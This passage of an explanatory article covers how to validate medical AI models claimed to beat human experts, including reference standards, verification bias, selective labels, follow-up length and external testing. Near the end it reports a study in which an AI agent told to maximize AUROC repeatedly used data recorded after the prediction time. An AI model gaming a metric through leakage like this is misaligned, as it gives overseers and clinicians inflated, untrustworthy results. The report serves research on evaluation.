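# How to validate an AI model claimed to outperform human experts

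## What a claim to outperform experts asserts

Validation means testing an AI model on cases that its developers did not use to build it. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from medicine, where the model is usually a program that takes in a scan, a photograph or a patient's record and scores how likely some condition is. Developers supply thousands of past cases with the right answers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores fit those answers. Because nobody writes the rules behind the score, the finished model may rely on the signs that a doctor looks for or on something else in the data, and its developers often cannot say which.

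In April 2026 BMJ Group, the publisher of the medical journal *Gut*, announced REDMOD, a model for early pancreatic cancer, as "more accurate than radiologists", while adding that it still needs testing in high-risk patients. The quoted phrase is incomplete without the task, the population, the experts used for comparison, the measure of performance, and the conditions under which those experts worked.

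### The five parts of a complete claim

A Microsoft study shows how much these parts can change the meaning of a headline result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that an AI system reached the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for physicians. The task was to start from a summary of two or three sentences and reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, with a language model answering from the case file. The population was 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases that are hard and instructive. The physicians attempted only the latest 56. They were 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who might ordinarily send many of these patients to a specialist. The measure was the share of diagnoses that another language model, using a scoring guide written by physicians, marked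 as right or nearly right. The conditions barred the physicians from using search engines or any other online source, because the answers are published online.

With all of those qualifications included, the finding is that the system was right four times as often on hard teaching cases as generalists who could not look anything up. That is still a striking result, but a much narrower one than the headline suggests. Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who has none, because none of the 304 patients was healthy.

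Other claims are closer to complete. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025), on the PANORAMA study, names the task, the patients, the 68 radiologists and the measure. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* (Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko, 2026) points out the conditions: the radiologists had no clinical history, no earlier scans and no colleagues to consult.

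Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on the conditions in which the experts are tested. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that added 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. A model that missed 20% would therefore beat the radiologists at work but lose to them in the laboratory. The paper attributes most of the gap to the rarity of cancer in daily work, but acknowledges that the two settings differed in other ways. An experiment can make experts perform better than they do at work, as this laboratory session did, or worse, for example by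 withholding the earlier scans they would normally compare.

### The measures, from one table

An example with imaginary figures can illustrate the role of the measure. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, and biopsies and years of follow-up later establish that 100 of them had cancer. Radiologists read all the scans, and so does a model.

| | People with cancer flagged (of 100) | People without cancer flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
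|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 70 | 45 | 70% | 95% | 61% |
| Model, low threshold | 90 | 180 | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Model, high threshold | 72 | 36 | 72% | 96% | 67% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a reader flags, which for the radiologists was 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the reader leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The radiologists flagged 115 people, of whom 70 had cancer, or 61%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here 10%.

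Whether the model beat the radiologists depends on the measure. With the low threshold, the model has higher sensitivity (90% against 70%) but lower specificity (80% against 95%). Its positive predictive value is also lower, since two of every three people it flags are healthy. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are right, is 81% for the model and 92.5% for the radiologists. But accuracy is a poor measure when the condition is uncommon, because a program that flagged nobody would score 90%. Real announcements have the same ambiguity. BMJ Group supported the phrase "more accurate" with REDMOD's sensitivity, 73% against the radiologists' 39%, while GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reported that the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons.

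The bottom row of the table shows the same model on the same scans, but with a higher threshold, the score above which the model flags a case. With a higher threshold, the model flags fewer people both with and without the condition, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. This imaginary model now slightly outperforms the radiologists in every column, so whether it outperforms them depends partly on the threshold someone chose.

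Whoever sets the decision threshold should base it on the harm that each kind of error does, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold between 5% and 40%. At 40%, surgeons would accept only up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

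In the table, the model at its low threshold finds 20 more cancers than the radiologists and raises 135 more false alarms, or about seven false alarms for each extra cancer. Someone who would accept nine false alarms per extra cancer would be right to prefer the model, and someone who would accept only one and a half would be right to prefer the radiologists.

Researchers often try to avoid choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the fraction of pairs, each made up of one person with cancer and one without, in which the model gives the higher score to the person with cancer. The 100 people with cancer and the 900 without form 90,000 such pairs, so if the model scores the person with cancer higher in 82,800 of them, its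 AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, but they insist that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, but a clinician relying on the new probabilities would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

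Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. Evans and colleagues put the prevalence of cancer in ordinary breast screening at about 0.3%, far below the 10% in the table. If the model kept its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% in a screening population of 10,000, it would flag 27 of the 30 people with cancer, along with 1,994 healthy people. Its positive predictive value would drop from 33% to 1.3% without any change in the model. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but in practice they may also shift when the patients change.

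### Three claims that run together

Even a complete claim about accuracy can mean more than one thing. The most modest version is that the model was more accurate than the experts on a particular test set. That test set may be internal, made up of held-out cases from the same source as the training data, or external, made up of cases from sites, populations or periods not used to build or tune the model. A model's accuracy can differ between the two. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that tells a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Its accuracy was 86.5% on internal test data and 78.6% on external test data.

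A stronger claim is that the model will be more accurate than experts on future patients. An external test provides some evidence for this, and an internal test provides much less. Both tests, however, use past cases that somebody selected.

The boldest claim is that people fare better when doctors use the model. A model could be more accurate than every radiologist and still not achieve this. Doctors also have to trust the model's flags, follow-up tests have to find the disease, treatment has to help more at that point than it would have later, and the false alarms must not do more harm than the early diagnoses do good.

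There is much less published evidence for bolder claims. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, collected the papers behind 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe and sorted them by level of evidence. The accuracy of the software working alone is a low level. The higher levels are, in ascending order, radiologists' performance with and without the software, its effect on treatment, its effect on patients' health, and its cost to society. Of the 421 papers added in the latest update, 57% tested stand-alone accuracy and about 24% tested anything at a higher level. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

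The 24% overstates the evidence that patients do better, because a study of radiologists' accuracy with the software is enough to count toward it. Reviews that looked specifically for health outcomes have found very little evidence on them. The 2026 review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covered 20 studies of AI in bedside and field imaging and found none that measured patients' health outcomes, though one had enrolled more than 30,000 people. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, found that imaging models for the disease had not been shown to lead to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operable tumors or longer survival.

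None of this makes the accuracy results wrong. They answer a smaller question than the one patients care about.

### What the experts can see

When a model is right and an expert is wrong, what happens if someone shows the expert the answer?

Radiologists often find that a cancer on this year's mammogram was already visible on the previous one. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists missed 15 of the inserted cancers during daily work. In the laboratory session, at least one of the six readers found each of those 15, and all six found seven of them. A model that marks the spot on such a scan lets the radiologist examine it and confirm or reject the flag.

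Sometimes the expert saw the sign but weighed it differently. Evans and colleagues distinguish failures of search from errors of interpretation, in which a radiologist notices a feature and judges it harmless. Pointing to the feature again won't settle the disagreement, but the radiologist knows which feature is in dispute, and a biopsy of that spot can settle it.

Sometimes experts cannot see any sign of the answer even when they know it. Eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan et al., 2025) describes a model trained on about 2,000 such photographs that reached an AUROC of 0.75, and lists an earlier model, trained on nearly 1.8 million, that reached 0.97.

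*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The models achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on external data. No single feature that the researchers tested could explain this performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the distribution of diseases gave 0.61. The models kept working on images that the researchers had filtered until no anatomy was discernible.

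REDMOD's developers also claim that their model detects "visually occult" cancers, which they define as cancers with no discernible mass even when an expert goes back to the scan.

Experts can learn to see features they previously could not. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognize newly identified retinal features that differ between the sexes. Before the training, the doctors performed at chance, no better than a group of non-experts; afterward they did significantly better. A claim that experts cannot see a feature therefore applies to experts at a certain date. Teaching may change it, though nobody can count on that when even the researchers cannot name the feature.

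If experts cannot see the sign a model relies on, they cannot check any single output by looking at the image. A radiologist who takes a second look at a normal-looking scan that the model flagged will find nothing, whether the flag is right or wrong. A heat map of the regions that influenced the model is of limited help because, as Delavari and colleagues caution in their 2025 paper, such maps mark an area without identifying which feature in it the model used. The evidence has to come from many cases whose answers were established without the image, such as from the sex in a patient's record, the result of a biopsy, or a diagnosis made two years later.

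Validation begins with choosing a standard of truth. The next steps are to collect cases from other sites and compare the model with experts on the same cases. Evaluators then look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the data without reflecting the disease, and run other checks for signals that no expert can see. After that, they run the model on new patients while nobody acts on its output. Trials come last because only they can show whether decisions and health improve when doctors use the model.

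## Choosing a reference standard that does not rest on expert opinion

A reference standard is the procedure for deciding the correct answer to each test case before scoring a model. The cheapest one is to ask a panel of experts. That is good enough for many purposes, but not for testing whether a model beats experts, because whenever the model is right and the panel is wrong, the test counts the model's answer as an error.

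### The ceiling set by expert labels

Suppose a panel labels 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer and gets 900 right. A model gets 950 right, and its errors are independent of the panel's, so it is equally likely to err whether the panel was right or wrong. The model matches the panel's label on 95% of the 900 scans the panel got right, which is 855, and on 5% of the 100 it got wrong, which is 5, because both give the same wrong answer. Scored against the panel's labels, the model's measured accuracy is therefore 860 out of 1,000, or 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%.

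A second expert is also right on 900 scans but shares half of the panel's errors. The expert and the panel are both right on 850 scans and both wrong on 50, so the expert scores 90% for agreement with the panel. The model scores lower even though it makes half as many mistakes as the expert. The model is right on 95 of the 140 scans where it disagrees with the panel.

Even a perfect model would score only 90% here, and a model could score higher only by repeating the panel's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a telephone caller has finished speaking, estimates that about 97.1% of its own test labels are right. A score much above that would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors.

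Experts tend to share errors because they learned the same signs and find the same cases hard. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (2025) warns that a model trained on experts' labels will reproduce any systematic mistakes in them. If the reference standard is also expert opinion, such a model could outscore a better one trained on biopsy results.

If the panel's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the measured accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the correction for people checking an AI's answers. It takes the share of answers the checkers accept, subtracts their chance of accepting a wrong answer, and divides by the difference between their chances of accepting a right answer and a wrong one. For the model above, this gives (0.86 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.95, which is correct. For the second expert, it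 gives (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1, although that expert is wrong on one scan in ten. The correction works only when the errors are independent, and experts' errors usually aren't.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth assumes that humans are better than any model trained on those labels. It also proposes a way to estimate accuracy when nobody knows the true answers.

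Expert labels can also make a weak model look as good as the experts. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labeled, and scored three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models against the majority label. One task was to detect medical devices, such as tubes or pacemakers. Where all five labelers agreed, the three radiologists averaged 98% accuracy and Google's Gemini 3 scored 72%. Where the labelers split three to two, the radiologists fell to 67% and Gemini 3 to 62%. When labelers are this divided, nobody can reliably match the majority, so good and bad readers score nearly the same.

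Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the labelers agreed. This helps identify a weak model but does little to show that a strong one outperforms experts, because the cases on which all the experts agree are mostly those where a model has the least room to improve on them.

### Alternatives to expert labels, and what they cost

The alternatives below run roughly from the most to the least independent of what an expert saw in the image.

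In **tissue diagnosis**, a pathologist examines cells from a biopsy or an operation. Pathologists are experts too, but they judge different evidence from radiologists, so they are unlikely to make the same errors. Obtaining tissue is invasive, so doctors do it only when they have a reason to. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) used biopsy results for 100 mammography cases that doctors had already referred for biopsy, 61 of which proved to be cancer. The AI had higher sensitivity than the radiologists (95% against 82%) but lower specificity (10% against 56%). Its overall accuracy was 62%, compared with 61% for flagging every case as cancer. Because the sample contained no women with unremarkable mammograms, neither specificity figure applies to ordinary screening.

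**A more accurate independent test.** *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) checked two commercial programs for reading chest X-rays against CT scans, which show the chest in far more detail. This limited the study to patients who needed both scans within two weeks of each other, or within two days for conditions that change quickly.

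The CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities. The researchers then excluded 1,592 of them, including three quarters of the lung nodules, because radiologists judged that they did not show on the X-ray or did not matter clinically. Flagging one of these neither raised nor lowered a program's score. That rule is reasonable for comparing two products on what an X-ray can be expected to show, but in a test of whether a model beats radiologists, it would again limit the model to what experts can see, because it would get no credit for finding anything they could not. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) also had radiologists sort the CT findings by whether they were visible on the X-ray.

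Even with an objective test, someone must still decide which results count as a case. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (2026) lists five standards that studies have used to define a blocked heart artery, and cautions against pooling the studies' results without checking that their standards match.

Researchers can follow patients for years and see who is diagnosed with the disease. *AI as an independent second reader* (2025) ran an AI system on 42,236 Dutch screening mammograms and took the outcomes over four years from the national cancer registry. Follow-up can reveal a cancer that nobody biopsied because nobody suspected it at the time. But it delays the results. The mammograms dated from 2016 to 2018 and the results appeared in 2025, by which time a hospital may have replaced both its scanners and its software. The PANORAMA study of pancreatic cancer combined follow-up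 with tissue samples. It used tissue to confirm every cancer, and either tissue or at least three years of follow-up to confirm that everyone else did not have cancer.

The reference standard can be a later event, such as death or an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one. MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening, used interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial needed about 106,000 women because such events are rare.

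An interval cancer is also not always a missed cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed the earlier scans for 46 interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 41% and judged only 17% to be clear misses. A high AI score on the earlier scan also does not prove that the AI had found the cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) describes 18 interval cancers, 10 of which had received an intermediate or elevated score. The tool had marked the right spot in only three. If a study checks only whether the woman later had cancer, all ten would count as correct detections.

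Death is the reference standard that depends least on opinion, but people die of causes other than the disease being studied, and successful treatment prevents the deaths researchers are waiting to observe.

**Expert consensus** is quick and cheap to obtain, and sometimes nothing better exists. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) used the consensus of three senior radiologists as its reference standard for blood clots in the lungs. Each pair of radiologists agreed closely, with kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87 to 0.89. The paper presents this agreement as a sign of reliability, but experts who make the same mistakes would also agree closely.

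At the very least, the reference standard should exclude the output of the model being tested. A 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticizes a study of software for reading X-rays of dogs and cats in which the correct answer was the median of the radiologists' readings and the software's own output.

### Verification bias

A study that uses biopsies still depends on expert opinion if experts chose whom to biopsy. The resulting error is called verification bias, and the imaginary 1,000 people from the earlier table show how large it can be. Of the 100 with cancer, the radiologists flagged 70 and the model, at its low threshold, flagged 90. Suppose the model's 90 included 66 of the radiologists' 70, plus 24 cancers the radiologists missed. Suppose also that doctors biopsy only the people the radiologists flagged, and that the study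 counts everyone else as healthy.

| | Cancers flagged, truth known for everyone | True sensitivity | Cancers flagged, only radiologists' flags biopsied | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 70 of 100 | 70% | 70 of 70 | 100% |
| Model | 90 of 100 | 90% | 66 of 70 | 94% |

The 30 cancers that the radiologists missed are no longer counted as cancers, so the radiologists' sensitivity rises to 100% whatever their skill. The 24 of those cancers that the model found are counted as false alarms. The model's sensitivity then appears six percentage points lower than the radiologists', when it is actually 20 points higher.

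A reader can spot the problem by checking how a study determined which cases were negative. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that only seven linked negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening detected.

In Norwegian screening data, leaving out interval cancers inflated the sensitivity of both the radiologists and the AI, but it inflated the radiologists' more. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) covers 5,977 cancers that radiologists detected at screening and 1,812 interval cancers. When the AI flagged the 3% of mammograms with the highest scores, it caught 81.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 19% of the interval cancers. If only screen-detected cancers are counted, the radiologists' sensitivity is 100% by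 definition and the AI's is 81.5%. With interval cancers included, the radiologists' sensitivity falls to 77% and the AI's to 67%.

In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), 46% of the patients had no biopsy, and in the rest doctors sampled only the spots that radiologists had identified. The paper acknowledges that its reference standard probably misses some cancers, so it emphasizes the comparison between AI and radiologists over the absolute accuracy of either. But that comparison is also unreliable, because the missing cancers are disproportionately those that radiologists overlooked, and a better model would have gained its advantage by finding them.

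Some studies leave out people without a biopsy instead of counting them as healthy. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* (2026) found this to be the most common source of bias in research on thyroid nodules, where tissue results generally exist only for nodules that surgeons removed. Cancer is more common among those nodules than among all the nodules doctors assess, which raises the positive predictive value. According to the paper, AI models trained and tested on such patients are likely to look better than they would in practice.

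### Selective labels

Sometimes an outcome can be observed only if an expert made a particular decision about the person. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, and verification bias is the medical version of this problem. Bail is the standard example. As *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, reoffending before trial can be observed only among defendants whom a judge released. If a model rates a detained defendant as safe, nobody can find out whether the rating was right.

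*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that judges may have information that the records omit, so detained defendants might not have behaved like released ones with similar records. A judge who released someone with a bad record may have had a good reason, and that reason may not apply to the people who stayed in jail. Researchers can instead ask experts to guess the missing outcomes, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. These guesses may be the best information available, but they put expert opinion back into the reference standard.

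Selective labels can hide the fact that a model does worse than guessing on patients who were never tested. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery by catheterization, threading a tube into the arteries, but they do this only for patients who worry them. The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had the procedure, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models achieved an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on such patients. The AUROC was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, when the researchers tested the models on about 66,000 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, using major heart problems or death within 30 days as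 the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have a blockage that the ECG does not show. Based on symptoms and blood tests, doctors catheterize 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have a blockage, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. If doctors also test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 30% of those patients have a blockage, a model trained on tested patients will wrongly predict that a blockage is more likely in patients with normal ECGs than in those with abnormal ones.

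The outcome changed along with the patients, but that alone would not explain why some models work on untested patients while another ranks them in reverse order of risk. Thirty-day events are an imperfect stand-in for a missed blockage, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. Yet models trained to detect particular types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same patients and outcome, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Of the tenth of untested patients with the lowest predicted risk under the unstable angina model, 34.3% had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

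An evaluation limited to catheterized patients could not have exposed this. The researchers found it by looking at people whom doctors had not tested and using an outcome that did not depend on the test.

### Follow-up that ends too soon

Follow-up reduces verification bias only if it lasts long enough for missed cases to surface. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured this effect in Swedish screening data. For the same mammograms and the same decisions, radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram were counted, 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 months and 33% at 48 months.

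The radiologists look best at 12 months because a cancer they catch is usually diagnosed within weeks of recall, while one they miss may take years to appear. With short follow-up, the radiologists outperformed all three AI systems in the study, but at 36 months they were about level. Schurz and colleagues argue that this bias probably explains why an earlier review, which relied on 12 months of follow-up, concluded that 94% of AI systems were less accurate than radiologists. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, still required only 12 cancer-free months before counting a negative mammogram as truly negative.

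Longer follow-up is not always better, because some cancers diagnosed in the fourth year did not exist when the woman was screened. A sensitivity of 33% therefore does not mean that radiologists overlooked two thirds of visible cancers. Schurz and colleagues favor 36 months as the shortest period that avoids a bias toward radiologists, but their evidence is that radiologists and AI perform equally well at that length, which shows a lack of bias only if the two really are equally good. It is safer to report the comparison at several lengths of follow-up and see whether the winner changes.

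In the Dutch study, the radiologists' measured sensitivity depended on the length of follow-up. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* (2025) reports 580 positive mammograms in the study, made up of 291 screen-detected cancers, 102 interval cancers and 187 cancers that came to light later. If the researchers had stopped after the interval cancers, the radiologists' sensitivity would have been 291 of 393, or 74%. Including the later cancers lowers it to 50%. Under the shorter follow-up, any AI flag on one of those 187 mammograms would have counted as a false alarm. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the researchers making this point about mammograms flagged by the AI but not by human readers.

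### Disease that would never have caused harm

Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. The patient goes through surgery or radiation and gains nothing, but the case counts as a success in accuracy figures because the biopsy is positive. Even a perfect tissue diagnosis has this problem, since it shows that the disease is present but not how it would have progressed.

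In early results from MASAI, radiologists with AI support found 244 cancers, of which 60 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Without AI support, radiologists found 203, of which 38 were in situ. In situ cancers thus made up 22 of the 41 extra cases, and many such cancers never become dangerous. The Hospitalist reported that an accompanying editorial urged caution for this reason.

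Ritse Mann, who led the Dutch study, takes the opposite view of the cancers that AI found early in it. "These are real cancers that grow and do real harm," he told Comiteau (2025), in *AI as effective as radiologists in detecting breast cancer*. The Dutch data offer some support. Ciurescu and colleagues note that the interval and later cancers that only the AI had flagged were more often invasive, and were larger by the time of diagnosis.

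A study of old scans is a poor way to measure overdiagnosis. Nobody acted on the AI's flags, so if the AI flagged a harmless cancer that was never diagnosed, the study counts that flag as a false positive. Once a hospital uses the AI, doctors will biopsy the same spot and record a correct detection. The model's measured accuracy would improve, although the patient would be worse off.

Measuring overdiagnosis requires comparing whole groups over many years. If AI merely finds dangerous cancers sooner, the group screened with it should have fewer cancers later. In the MASAI trial, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to Ciurescu and colleagues, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers were only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI. The remaining 1.2 may include both cancers that the next screening round would have caught and cancers that would never have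 caused harm. Only later screening rounds and longer follow-up can separate the two.

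## Assembling test data from other sites

A model usually performs better on cases from its developers' own hospitals than on cases from elsewhere. Alice Yu and colleagues compared internal and external results for 86 medical imaging models, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* (2022). Accuracy was lower on external data for 70 of them, and substantially lower for 21.

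The loss in performance at a new site is small on average but varies widely. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict whether intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 had tested a model at a hospital that supplied no training data. Among those, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, but about half lost more than 0.05, and individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

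The AUROC can also understate how much a model's performance drops at a new site. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median AUROC loss of about 0.03 across six studies of CT and MRI models. Yet one model for neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% internally, 86% externally) while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models also typically stayed sensitive but lost specificity at other institutions. This can happen when a model gives higher scores to all images from a new site, which barely affects the AUROC but puts many more healthy people above the threshold.

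In the chest X-ray tests, the size of the performance loss depended more on which two datasets the researchers paired than on which model they used. The loss measured at one hospital therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss at another. Newer models don't clearly perform better at new sites. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) found that internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while external AUROCs trended downward.

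### Locking the model and sealing the answers

Evaluators should fix the model's version and threshold before running it on the test set, because a threshold chosen afterward partly reflects chance features of those cases. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 screening mammograms from six Swiss sites. They then chose the threshold that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity on those same mammograms. A hospital that adopted this threshold should expect somewhat worse results on its next patients. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it on the rest, but the study had only 130 cancers, too few to split.

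Someone other than the developers should hold the correct answers and score the model only once, because the best of several scores is likely to be partly luck. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, to a test with 200 cancers, and the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 85% on average by chance. Real versions of one model share many errors, so the gain from chance would be smaller.

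External data are independent only if no patient appears in both the training set and the test set. Evaluators must also remove any information recorded after the time of prediction. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. On records of 430,731 admissions, the AUROC rose by 0.07 when a model could use the length of the whole stay, procedures and late laboratory results, none of which a doctor would have at 24 hours. An external test may not catch this error, because other hospitals' records often contain the same fields.

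This matters more now that AI agents build such models themselves. Bao and colleagues gave several agents simulated records and asked them to maximize AUROC. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose fields recorded after admission in all ten runs. When the instructions told it to predict at admission and use nothing later, it chose such fields in none of ten runs.

Evaluators should also count the cases that a model cannot process. Blum and colleagues began with 28,016 mammograms but left out 4,256 because one site's machine was incompatible with the AI program for most of the study period, and another 485 because of other technical problems or incomplete images. These exclusions were reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a hospital with the incompatible machine would have had no AI result for any patient.

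Tests by outsiders are rare. Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, examined 287 studies of cancer prediction models published over two months in 2023. Of the 89 that included an external test, 78 tested a model developed in the same study. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that 83% of externally tested intensive care models relied on at least one of two public American databases. A model's designers may already be familiar with data their field has used for years, even if they didn't use it to develop the model.

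### Varying one thing at a time

Hospitals, machines, countries and years can all affect accuracy. If they all change together, a test can reveal a loss but not its cause.

Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five models on American mammograms and tested the four that had learned the task on images from China, India and the United Kingdom. All four lost between 0.165 and 0.320 in AUROC in each country. The best model on American images, a standard image-recognition network, fell from 0.867 to 0.568 in China, 0.547 in India and 0.630 in the UK. At 95% specificity, it found 47% of the cancers in the American images but only 11% to 14% in those from the other countries.

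Several features of the study help explain why these losses are much larger than the averages in the reviews. The models were research models, each trained on a single collection of scanned X-ray film. The researchers also chose which training stage of each model to use by its score on the same American images that they used for the internal result, which inflates that result.

The four collections differed in too many ways to identify the main cause. The Chinese images came from digital machines, while the American and British ones came from film. Cancer made up 40% of the American images, 70% of the Chinese, 23% of the Indian and 16% of the British. The methods for establishing the correct answer also differed. The switch from film to digital cannot be the whole explanation, because the best model still lost 0.236 on the British images.

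A better design compares sites that differ in only one respect, such as two machines in the same screening program or the same machine in two countries. The Swiss study came close, since its six sites belonged to one program and followed the same reading procedure but used machines from three manufacturers. But radiologists working without AI still found cancer at different rates on different machines, and Blum and colleagues had no clear explanation.

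The test data needs to represent each type of hospital separately. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian tumor models at 17 centers. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centers, where 26% of the tumors were malignant, and from 0.85 to 0.93 at other centers, where 10% were malignant.

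A model's performance also needs to be compared across time. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, which was tested on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. It predicted an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% in 2011, when 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so anyone who looked only at AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

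The reference standard should stay the same across sites. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a model's AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 on external data. But the reference standard also changed from laboratory-confirmed to self-reported diabetes, so some of the drop may reflect people misreporting whether they had the disease.

### Cases and non-cases from every site

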